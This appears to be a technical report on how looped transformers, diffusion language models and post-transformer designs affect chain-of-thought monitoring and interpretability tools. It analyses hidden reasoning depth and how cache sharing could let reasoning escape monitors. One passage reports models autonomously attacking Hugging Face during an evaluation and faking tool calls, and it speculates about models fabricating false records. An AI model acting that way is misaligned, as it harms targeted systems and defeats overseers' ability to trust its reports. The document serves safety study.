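Loopie appeared in the same month. According to an AI-written literature survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, it was the largest looped model up to then. It has 20 billion parameters, with 2 billion active per token, and runs its loop twice. A commenter on the essay understood Loopie's advantage as a speed gain of about 30% from better use of memory bandwidth, which its developers then used to make the model bigger.

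| Model | Parameters | Loops | Layers a token passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 loops |
| Ouro, 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2, 2026 | 3 billion | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie, 2026 | 20 billion | 2 | not given in the survey |

Loop counts have fallen since 2025, and the largest model in the table has one of the lowest. This suggests that a few loops currently make the best use of compute, though the survey found no direct test of more loops at frontier scale. The essay's guess for Astra is three or four loops.

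Developers may not need to train looped models from scratch. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes how to convert a finished transformer into a looped one. The method uses the transformer's early layers as the prelude and some later layers as the block and the coda, and drops the layers in between. But Nanbeige's developers got better results when they trained with loops from the beginning.

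### The argument from state tracking

There is also a theoretical case for recurrence. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that ordinary transformers are badly suited to keeping track of a changing situation. In general, tracking means updating a state s with each new input x:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. If each update requires the result of the one before, it has to happen in a higher layer than the last, so the number of layers limits how many such updates the model can make.

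In their example, a man called Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended suitable footwear for a river bank, but then answered that Fred would very probably find a cash machine there. Experiments on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, suggest how this happens. The river meaning emerged only in the model's deeper layers, and the shallow layers could not use that result when they processed later words. When the question about the cash machine came, the shallow layers had started again from the more common meaning.

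A model can get around the problem by writing "this is a river bank" in its chain of thought. Mozer and colleagues consider that wasteful for things people keep track of without effort. They compare it to constantly reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

Transformers do have shortcuts. A model can find out whether a string contains an odd number of ones by combining neighbouring digits in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, so a string of 1,000 digits needs only about ten layers. The depth limit applies to updates that a model can't combine in this way.

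The argument supports looping less than it first seems to. As Mozer and colleagues themselves stress, a looped transformer still moves its state to a deeper layer with every update, and looping only increases the number of layers available. To track a state indefinitely, the model would have to send results from a deep layer at one token to a shallow layer at the next, which would prevent developers from training it on all tokens in parallel. The "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026 has this kind of feedback. Raschka reports that the design shortened the written reasoning of a billion-parameter model without reducing its accuracy on mathematics, but that the reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

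So a laboratory that adopted looping to improve state tracking would have a reason to move on to designs that hide much more reasoning than the one reported for Astra.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

How much computation a loop can hide depends on the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without readable text in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by treating the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. They mark some points as readable, usually the input and output tokens. The depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

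Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the length. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. Researchers calculate an upper limit, because nobody can be sure of having found the shallowest circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,322 + 20·log₂T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum text length.

Sheffield and colleagues use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers and vectors of width d:

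depth ≈ L × (4·log₂d + log₂T + 17)

At a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. A loop multiplies the number of layers:

| Model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 × 86 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 × 2 × 86 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run eight times | 32 × 8 × 86 | 22,016 |

The first two models are equally deep. The essay on Astra's architecture suggests that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what it can compute. The third would be deeper than any open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text, since Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

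The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score mainly because of a repeated normalisation step that involves just 16 numbers and no learned weights, and so could hardly hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi K3's score more seriously because its linear attention adds a moderate amount of depth even in the most parallel form. They find this somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from extra layers. Monitoring the chain of thought may therefore be a little less reliable on K3 than its 93 layers alone would suggest.

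Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is also consistent with a large change in depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling it every three to four years. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

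A limit on depth may not guarantee much anyway. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument, and they told him that a limit is useful only if it is very low. Irving considers a limit in the hundreds too high to be a safeguard.

### How a shared cache could remove the limit

These calculations assume that depth resets to zero with every written token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a case where it might not reset.

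Storing separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory, and Geiping and colleagues present cache sharing between loops as one of the advantages of their design. Suppose a model runs ten loops but has room for only five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites the set from loop 1. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads what loop 6 computed for the previous one:

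token 1, loop 6 → token 2, loop 1 → token 2, loop 6 → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each new token can extend the chain by about five passes through the block. After 1,000 tokens, the longest path could include about 5,000 passes, none of which has to go through readable text. The model still needs the tokens, but they could be meaningless filler. If each loop has its own cache, loop 1 reads only what loop 1 wrote, and the usual limit applies.

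A model would have to learn to use such a path. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache, they halved its size but got a worse model, so they released the version with separate caches. OpenAI has not said how Astra's cache works, and Pachocki did not specify whether the comparison with GPT-4 referred to a single token or a whole answer. One commenter thought OpenAI's public statements would border on lies if Astra did share its cache in this way.

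### What Astra can do without writing

Another way to judge a model's hidden reasoning is to test what it can do without writing its reasoning out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test on 37 benchmarks, with a prompt that told Astra to give only the final answer. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of getting right. The paper puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5.

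The improvement was large on tasks that need several steps in a row. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, Astra's accuracy was 55% and GPT-5.5's was 1%. On a task where each answer determines what to look up next, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

The time estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks to show where Astra fails. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. In the main analysis, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19.

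The essay on cache sharing describes a separate test with long chains of arithmetic. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, or three times after a change that ruled out some statistical shortcuts.

Earlier work on open-weight models found that this time horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. If the same relationship held for Astra, a rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would correspond to 1.8 to 2.7 times as many layers, which roughly agrees with the two- to threefold increase that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But this match is only weak evidence that Astra is deeper than its predecessors, because the earlier experiments had several confounding factors, repeated layers probably add less than new ones, and better training could explain much of the gain.

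### Will the loop count rise?

Much of the disagreement about Astra concerns later models. Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's openness about depth but worried that the loop count might be set low for now and that OpenAI could raise it with little or no extra training. He also asked whether the new design makes it natural to add much more depth in the next training run. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might. He urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

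Raschka thinks the alarm is misplaced. He writes that looping is a small change to the architecture that adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and that it doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Larger models also tend to write less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the bigger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

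Raschka is right about two models of equal depth. The essay expressing more concern about Astra's architecture agrees with him on that but disagrees about how easily depth can be increased. An ordinary model with ten times as many layers would be slow and expensive to train, and nobody can deepen it afterwards. A laboratory could train a looped model cheaply with a few loops and then run it with more. Geiping and colleagues' model could use 64 loops even though it was rarely trained with that many.

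But the published results give little reason to add many more loops. That same model gained almost nothing on the standard tests above between 16 and 32 loops, and Nanbeige's developers decided that a third pass wasn't worth it. A leading model therefore seems unlikely to use dozens of loops soon, unless OpenAI has found something that didn't show up in the smaller experiments. A further doubling seems much more plausible, and it would equal several years of ordinary growth.

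It is hard to say how much depth would be dangerous. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own during an evaluation, and investigators reconstructed what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought. The models had also faked tool calls, the commands through which they act on other software. Greenblatt argues that with more hidden reasoning they could have built an elaborate false record that showed no trace of the plan. He guesses that twice the depth of GPT-4 is not enough to do this reliably, but that ten or twenty times might be.

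### Reading a looped model

If a looped model has learned to stop after different numbers of loops, its coda can turn the state after any loop into a prediction, which is useful to interpretability researchers. Geiping and colleagues save compute by comparing the predictions from successive loops and stopping once they hardly differ, which requires no additional training.

A monitor could read the same predictions. In an informal test on Ouro, the most likely token was the same after every loop in more than 95% of cases. The monitor could concentrate on the few per cent where it changed, although many of those changes affected only the wording. Decoding each loop still gives much less information than a chain of thought, because each loop yields one token rather than a connected argument. The model also doesn't depend on these readouts, and its state can carry information that the coda ignores.

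Probes should work after retraining, as long as researchers record the state after the same loop each time. Each loop may need its own probe, since the same direction could mean different things on the second loop and the twentieth. Models that choose a different number of loops for each token make this harder.

Steering needs more care in designs like that of Geiping and colleagues. Their training encourages the block to reach the same final state from any starting point, so later passes may erase a vector that researchers add to an early state. The vector's effect should last longer if they add it to e, because the block receives e on every pass. The same tendency could make activation patching misleading. If a researcher replaces an early state and the answer stays the same, the loop may have corrected the change.

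Apart from decoding, the verdicts in this table are expectations based on the published designs. They assume a separate cache for each loop.

| Tool | Size of break | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, sparse autoencoder, natural language autoencoder | needs only retraining | fix the loop, or train on states from all loops |
| Transcoder | needs only retraining | one layer's transcoder must cover its inputs on every pass |
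| Logit lens | none between loops if the loop count varied in training; otherwise needs retraining of a correction | apply the coda to the state |
| Steering vector | re-derived where the loop tends to erase changes | add the vector to e or to the last state |
| Activation patching | none for a fixed, small number of loops; re-derived where the loop erases changes | test several loops together |
| Attribution graph | re-derived | treat each pass as separate layers and include the repeated input e |
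| Attention-head analysis | none | one table per head for each loop |

Editing weights is less precise in a looped model, because a change to one matrix affects every pass rather than one step of the computation, as it would in an ordinary transformer. A shared cache would further complicate patching and attribution graphs, because researchers would also have to trace the paths from late loops at one token to early loops at the next.

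### Astra and the three tests

Geiping and colleagues' model uses full attention in every layer, so it still counts as a transformer, like the looped example in the first section. Looping would not change Astra's classification either, but outsiders can't apply the narrow or broad test to Astra because OpenAI has not published which kinds of attention it uses.

The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to classify. A version with full attention throughout would still pass the narrow test. But it feeds each token's final state into the next token, which brings back the sequential dependence that the 2017 design removed. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether it is still a modified transformer under the distance test.

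## Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks or random words and turns it into text over several steps, changing many positions at once. Researchers call ordinary language models autoregressive because they write one token at a time and base each on the ones before it. Diffusion models can write several times as fast, but no developer has said a frontier model produces its main output this way. The network inside a diffusion model is usually a transformer, and most white-box tools should work on it after some adjustment.

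### Training on hidden words

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, by masked diffusion. For each training text, the software picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability t. The model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and training minimises

L(θ) = −E[(1/t) Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x_t)]

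Here x_t is the partly hidden text, and the sum runs over the hidden positions. E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of what to hide. Dividing by t compensates for how few tokens are hidden when t is small. At t = 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute to the loss, so each one counts ten times as much as it would at t = 1.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", t is 0.5, and the software hides "France", "is" and "Paris". If the model assigns those words probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 2 × (1.61 + 0.11 + 0.22), or about 3.9.

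LLaDA, like Google's BERT, learns by predicting hidden words. BERT's training always hid the same share of the words, but LLaDA's varies the share up to 100%, so LLaDA can also write a text from scratch.

### A sentence in three steps

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the software sets aside six tokens for the answer, all hidden. With three steps, t goes from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. In each step from t to a lower level s, the model predicts every hidden token, and the software then hides a fraction s/t of the predictions again, usually the ones with the lowest probability. It therefore hides four of six predictions in the first step, two of four in the second and none in the third.

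| Step | Text before the step | New tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | "The", "France" |
| 2 | The □ □ France □ □ | "capital", "of" |
| 3 | The capital of France □ □ | "is", "Paris" |

An autoregressive model would have needed six runs. But a diffusion model chooses each token in a step without taking account of the others chosen in that step. "Paris is the capital of France" also has six tokens. If the model gives that version a 40% chance and the other 60%, and draws all six tokens independently in one step, they all come from the same sentence only 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶ ≈ 5% of the time. If it draws two in the first step, both come from the same sentence 52% of the time. Using fewer steps is faster but causes more mistakes.

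The basic masked method can't correct a token after keeping it. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, uses random words instead of blanks and can revise any token until the whole block is finished.

### Generation order is separate from the network

Diffusion is a way of generating text, and it needs a network to make the predictions. That network can be a transformer. LLaDA uses one much like Llama 3, without the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma's weights can be loaded directly into the original Gemma 4 architecture to generate text from left to right. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes that model as replacing the standard transformer architecture with diffusion, but using diffusion doesn't rule out a transformer.

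LLaDA passes all three tests from the first section because every layer uses full attention, though in both directions instead of only backward. DiffusionGemma fails the narrow test only because it inherits Gemma 4's sliding windows, which are in most of its layers. It passes the broad test and should pass the distance test.

Some of the disagreement is about what "architecture" means. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everything the model computes while generating, including the repeated steps. In that sense, DiffusionGemma's architecture is very different from Gemma 4's, though the transformer inside is the same.

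### How good the models are

LLaDA roughly matched Llama 3 8B in general knowledge, scoring 65.9 against 65.4 on MMLU, after training on 2.3 trillion tokens compared with Llama's 15 trillion. It did worse on the harder reasoning tasks in BBH, scoring 49.8 against 57.6 for Llama and 70.4 for Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of similar size. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

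Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. Deutscher (2026), in *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*, reported its release in June. The model refines 256 tokens at a time, in about 12 steps on average. Google DeepMind compared it with several others:

| Model | Parameters | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Tokens per second |
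|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, left to right | 25 billion | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | 25 billion | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 25 billion | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 100 billion | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion | 14 billion | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2 | undisclosed | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

The speeds are only a rough guide because the hardware differed and Gemma 4's figure includes speculative decoding. When DiffusionGemma writes from left to right (third row), it recovers most of the lost quality on science questions, so the main cause of that loss is filling in many tokens at once. On coding, it recovers less than a third of the loss. The comparison leaves out Gemini Diffusion, a closed Google model from 2025.

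Mercury, from the American company Inception, is the main commercial family. The first version, from February 2025, already wrote over 1,000 tokens per second, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury, the first commercial-scale diffusion large language model*. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announced Mercury 3 in October 2026. Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury, accepts up to a million tokens and writes 1,068 per second.

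Inception reports that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are small, fast models and not their developers' best. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with low- and mid-tier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So the strongest diffusion model whose developer has published comparisons is still well short of the frontier. Dieleman (August 2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, wrote that modern language models are still mostly autoregressive.

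### Would a frontier laboratory switch?

Speed is the best reason to use diffusion language models. When a chip generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time moving weights and cached data, not calculating. A DiffusionGemma step processes 256 tokens but takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as Gemma 4 needs to generate one. Each step yields about 20 finished tokens on average, so DiffusionGemma generates text much faster.

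This advantage shrinks when many people use the same chip. An autoregressive model can then produce one token for each of them with every pass over the weights, and at around 32 or more simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 produces more total output than DiffusionGemma. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for large numbers of users, so that threshold could change. But large providers serve many requests together, so diffusion may give them faster answers without lowering their costs.

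Diffusion models also learn more from limited text. An autoregressive model makes the same six predictions each time it trains on a six-token sentence, while a masked diffusion model can train on any of 63 combinations of hidden tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which diffusion models beat autoregressive ones when both trained repeatedly on limited data. The greater variety of predictions probably helps explain this result. The benefit matters only to a developer that runs short of good text before it runs short of compute, because repeated training uses a lot of compute.

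An early objection to diffusion language models was the compute needed to train them. Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to predict text equally well. They later argued that this comparison was unfair, because the diffusion objective gives only an upper limit on the model's prediction error, and that predicting text is an indirect measure of usefulness anyway. In their experiments, which used up to 10²³ operations, LLaDA performed comparably to autoregressive models trained on the same data across six tasks. They did not fit scaling curves, though, so it is unclear from these results which method would do better with far more compute. A laboratory can also avoid most of the extra computation by converting a finished model to diffusion, as Google DeepMind did.

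Caching was a more practical problem. In LLaDA every token attends to every other, so changing one word alters the keys and values throughout the text, and the software can't cache them for reuse. DiffusionGemma writes in blocks. After finishing a block, it processes the block from left to right, adds its keys and values to an ordinary KV cache and never changes the block again.

Reinforcement learning is harder too, because it uses the probability of each sampled answer. An autoregressive model can calculate this exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A masked diffusion model can generate the same answer's tokens in many orders, and its training objective gives only a bound on the total probability. LLaDA was trained without reinforcement learning, which Nie and colleagues blame for it scoring slightly below the instruction-tuned Llama 3. DiffusionGemma had a reinforcement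 learning stage that also trained it to finish in fewer steps. This stage raised its average score on the science and coding tests by 10 points and its output per step from 5 tokens to nearly 20.

Developers have therefore at least partly answered most of the objections, but diffusion still reduces quality, most of all on the tasks where a frontier laboratory could least accept it. On the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. Diffusion seems more likely to spread first in products where speed matters most, such as voice assistants. However, a model like DiffusionGemma can write either by diffusion or from left to right, so a leading model could use diffusion for quick replies and still write its hardest answers from left to right.

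### An activation for every step

In an autoregressive transformer, a layer and a position identify a residual-stream vector. A diffusion model recomputes the vectors for the whole block at each step, so researchers must also specify the step. With DiffusionGemma's 30 layers, 256 positions and 12 steps, one block has 92,160 vectors instead of 7,680. The vector at one position may represent a blank or a random word at the first step, a guess at the fourth and a settled word at the tenth.

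In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA and on Dream-7B, a diffusion model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5. They gave the models partly hidden texts and trained separate autoencoders for hidden and visible positions. The features were interpretable enough that one language model could describe them and another could use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream also worked on its instruction-tuned version, except in the deepest layer.

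When the model filled in the positions it was most confident about first, the features at a word's position kept changing in the deep layers after the word was fixed, as the model added other words around it. A researcher who records only the step in which a word first appears could miss much of what the model later represents at that position.

Wang and colleagues steered the models by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 steps. They scored the result by how strongly the concept appeared in the text, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, steering scored up to 0.38 in Dream and −0.02 in Qwen2.5, but in one middle layer Qwen2.5 scored higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.11 for Dream. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had the most effect in the early steps, before most words were settled.

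*ILRR* (2026) describes a method that moves the new text's activations towards those of a reference text. At each step, it hides the same share of tokens in the reference as in the new text, which avoids comparing a nearly blank draft with a finished text.

Researchers may not even have to retrain their tools for DiffusionGemma. The August 2026 post *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* reports that linear probes for 56 concepts, fitted on Gemma 4, largely kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma. Steering vectors for 11 concepts also carried over, as did the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for the average effect of later layers. These results depend on DiffusionGemma having started as Gemma 4.

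Activation patching would take more care with these models, though none of these studies tested it. Changing a vector in one step affects the next only if it alters what the model passes between steps. Researchers would also have to use the same random choices in both runs, or the model might fill in different positions first in each.

### Can people read what passes between steps?

Like a looped transformer, a diffusion model runs the same layers repeatedly, which could hide a lot of reasoning. In a masked model such as LLaDA, only a partly finished text passes from one step to the next. DiffusionGemma also passes on a vector for each position:

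s = Σ_v p(v)e_v

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to word v and e_v is that word's embedding. If the model is undecided between "Paris" and "The", s is a blend of the two. People can read the draft directly, but not the vectors.

Engels and colleagues calculated how opaque serial depth depends on whether the vectors count as readable. If they don't, the longest hidden chain runs through all 48 permitted steps, with an upper limit of 608,016 operations, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If they do, the limit is 23,571 operations, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

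They then tested whether the model needed any information in the vectors that people couldn't read. Restricting each vector to its eight most probable words did not reduce scores in coding, mathematics or science. Most words with a substantial probability were guesses at the final word in that position or a neighbouring one. Stricter limits lowered scores, but *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* found that more steps and a gentler sampling method largely prevented this, even with a single word per position.

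The vectors can still carry some computation. The same researchers asked DiffusionGemma to choose a letter and then write the one three places later, and it usually answered "G, J". When they made H more probable in the vector for the first letter, while keeping G the most probable, the second letter shifted towards K. The model was therefore working on both candidates at once. The effect did not appear in multiplication, and where it did appear, the researchers could still interpret the vector as a mixture of words.

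These results are reassuring, but they cover only one model. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, could make the vectors much harder to read. One such design is continuous diffusion, which refines vectors throughout and turns them into words later, so its drafts might not be readable at all. Dieleman says it is making a comeback after methods that work on words largely replaced it for several years.

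### Reasoning written out of order

An autoregressive model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the written answer can't influence the reasoning. Inside a DiffusionGemma block, the answer and the reasoning can influence each other, so the model might settle on an answer first and then fill in reasoning that leads to it.

The paper *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* replaced parts of the chain of thought with random words and checked whether the answer changed. The answer tended to stay the same on easy problems, where it had often settled before the reasoning did. It was more likely to change on harder problems, where it settled only after the reasoning. This fits the usual argument for monitoring the reasoning on hard tasks.

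DiffusionGemma writes in blocks and can't go back to a finished one. With reasoning switched on, its responses average about 4,000 tokens, or 16 blocks, so the final answer to a long problem can't affect most of the reasoning before it. LLaDA lacks this protection because it can refine a whole response at once.

The software can also save every draft, which gives monitors more to check. If an answer stopped changing before its reasoning appeared, the reasoning may be a justification written afterwards. Engels and colleagues found in tests that a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's chain of thought as from Gemma 4's.

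The table covers diffusion models that use a transformer and produce a draft in words at each step. Verdicts marked "expected" are based on how the models work.

| Tool | Size of break | Evidence or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | needs only retraining, or nothing for a converted model | *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* |
| Steering vector | needs only retraining | Wang and colleagues; choose the steps and positions to steer |
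| Sparse autoencoder | needs only retraining | Wang and colleagues; train on unfinished drafts |
| Natural language autoencoder, transcoder | needs only retraining | expected |
| Logit lens | needs at most retraining of a correction | *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning*, for the Jacobian lens |
| Activation patching | re-derived | expected; match the steps and random choices, and trace what passes between steps |
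| Attribution graph | re-derived | expected; one graph per step, with links between steps |
| Attention-head analysis | none | expected; one table per head for each step, with weights in both directions |

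## Companies trying to replace the transformer outright

The models discussed so far mostly keep the transformer and change part of it. A few companies and researchers think the transformer itself is the obstacle, and their designs could stop more white-box tools from working. Their models are still small. The largest one below has 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth of Kimi K3's total, and began as one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

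### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

Pathway is mainly worried about long tasks. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers don't reliably extend their written reasoning to problems longer than those they trained on. They want a model whose behaviour over a long run is predictable from short tests. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, gave more practical reasons when Lorica (2026) interviewed her for *What Comes After Transformers?* She saw limited context and memory as bottlenecks in 2023 and 2024, and thinks putting every step into words is a poor way to reason.

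The design, BDH for short, is a network of artificial neurons. Training fixes some of the connections between them, while others, called synapses, change as the model reads. If activity in neuron i leads to activity in neuron j, the synapse between them gets stronger:

σ(i, j) ← σ(i, j) + y(i)·x(j)

With activities of 0.5 and 0.8, the synapse gains 0.4. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning.

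A network of 32,768 neurons would have over a billion synapses in every layer. The version that runs on GPUs therefore keeps a compressed table ρ, with 256 numbers per neuron:

ρ ← (ρ + vxᵀ)U

Here x holds the activity of all the neurons at the current token, v is a 256-number summary of the previous layer's output, and U rotates or fades older entries. The model reads the table by multiplying it by x. This is linear attention with x as both key and query, so BDH passes the broad test for a transformer, although Pathway calls it a post-transformer architecture. The distance test is harder to apply because BDH has attention and something like feed-forward layers, but every layer uses the same weights, and its activations are very wide and mostly zero.

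Kosowski and colleagues trained BDH models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and compared them with transformers in the style of GPT-2, from 2019. On translation, a variant of BDH with extra gates matched the transformers at every size they tested. But the comparison matched models by parameter count, not computation. An eight-layer BDH uses each of its main parameters about eight times per token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses most of its parameters once, so models of equal size can require different amounts of computation, as with the looped model of Geiping and colleagues.

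In August 2026 Pathway presented a system that reasons without text. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model with 150 million parameters that solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It reads the examples into a memory S, updates a workspace H several times, and decodes only the last state:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

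With two attempts per puzzle, BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the public evaluation set at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost, or about 11 times after a price cut. BDH-CQ's result is a record for low cost but not for ability, since OpenAI's much older o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI, according to the blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. BDH-CQ should also be cheaper than Luna because it trained only on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general assistant.

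The most informative results come from puzzles that got steadily longer. Engdahl and colleagues showed the model how to sort two to four bars by height, then tested it with more bars. It was nearly perfect with up to five bars but solved only one of 24 problems with eight. When the examples included one with eight bars, it solved 13 of 24 problems, all of which it had failed without that example. So the model does learn from examples, but it has trouble with problems longer than the ones it has seen, which is the weakness Pathway set out to fix.

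### Is BDH easier to interpret?

Pathway says it designed BDH to be interpretable, and the idea is plausible. BDH's activations are never negative, and only about 5% of its neurons are active on a typical token. A sparse autoencoder has to impose both properties on a transformer's activations after training, but BDH has them built in, so researchers might be able to study its neurons directly.

The main evidence is a pair of synapses in a model trained on European Parliament transcripts. In both English and French, one strengthened when the text mentioned a currency and the other when it mentioned a country. To check the currency synapse, Kosowski and colleagues generated 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. A random currency sentence had a higher synapse value than a random politics sentence about 95% of the time.

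That result is real but limited. The team found the synapses by searching for entries that separated sentences with a concept from sentences without it. In another model they examined, a single head has 8,192 neurons and therefore 67 million possible synapses, so it would be surprising if none tracked currencies. A linear probe could also probably find a concept as easy as currencies in any competent language model. The experiment did not include a transformer for comparison, and two clear examples are little evidence about millions of others.

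A subtler problem is that the GPU version doesn't store the synapses. The researchers had to reconstruct them from the history of neuron activity and drop the negative values that position encoding introduces. The "currency synapse" is therefore a derived quantity, like the attention tables for Mamba. The running model reads from the compressed table instead.

The claim that BDH is easier to interpret than a transformer is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has shown it yet. It is even harder to check for BDH-CQ, because Pathway keeps that model's dimensions and exact update rules secret. Outside auditors reproduced the ARC score without access to the weights, so they could not have used any white-box tools.

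### LeCun's predictive models

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company, objects to what language models learn to predict. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details nobody could foresee, such as how leaves will move. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary. It encodes the visible part x of a video and the hidden part y as vectors, and a predictor P learns to get from one to the other:

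loss = ‖P(Enc(x)) − Enc′(y)‖

The encoders could get a low training loss without learning anything useful by giving every input the same vector. To help prevent this, the training software sets the weights of Enc′ to a slow-moving average of Enc's weights and sends no gradients through Enc′.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm by searching for actions whose predicted result was close to a goal image. Meta mostly compared it with other video and robotics models, so the results are little evidence of whether JEPA could replace a leading language model.

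V-JEPA 2's encoder is itself a transformer. As with text diffusion, the big change is what the network learns to predict, and many tools should only need retraining. The logit lens is an exception because the model has no vocabulary to score.

### Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine

Sakana AI, a Japanese company co-founded by transformer co-inventor Llion Jones, thinks ordinary networks neglect the timing of neural activity. Its 2025 paper *Continuous Thought Machines* describes a model that processes the same input over a series of internal steps. At each step, a shared network passes information between neurons, and each neuron then applies its own small network to the signals it has recently received.

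The model represents information by which neurons are active together. In simplified form, the synchronisation of neurons i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = Σ zᵢ(t)zⱼ(t)

summed over the steps so far. Two neurons with activities of 1, 0, 1 have a synchronisation of 2, while a third with 0, 1, 0 has a synchronisation of 0 with either of them. The model uses these values both to produce its answer and to form the query with which it attends to the input.

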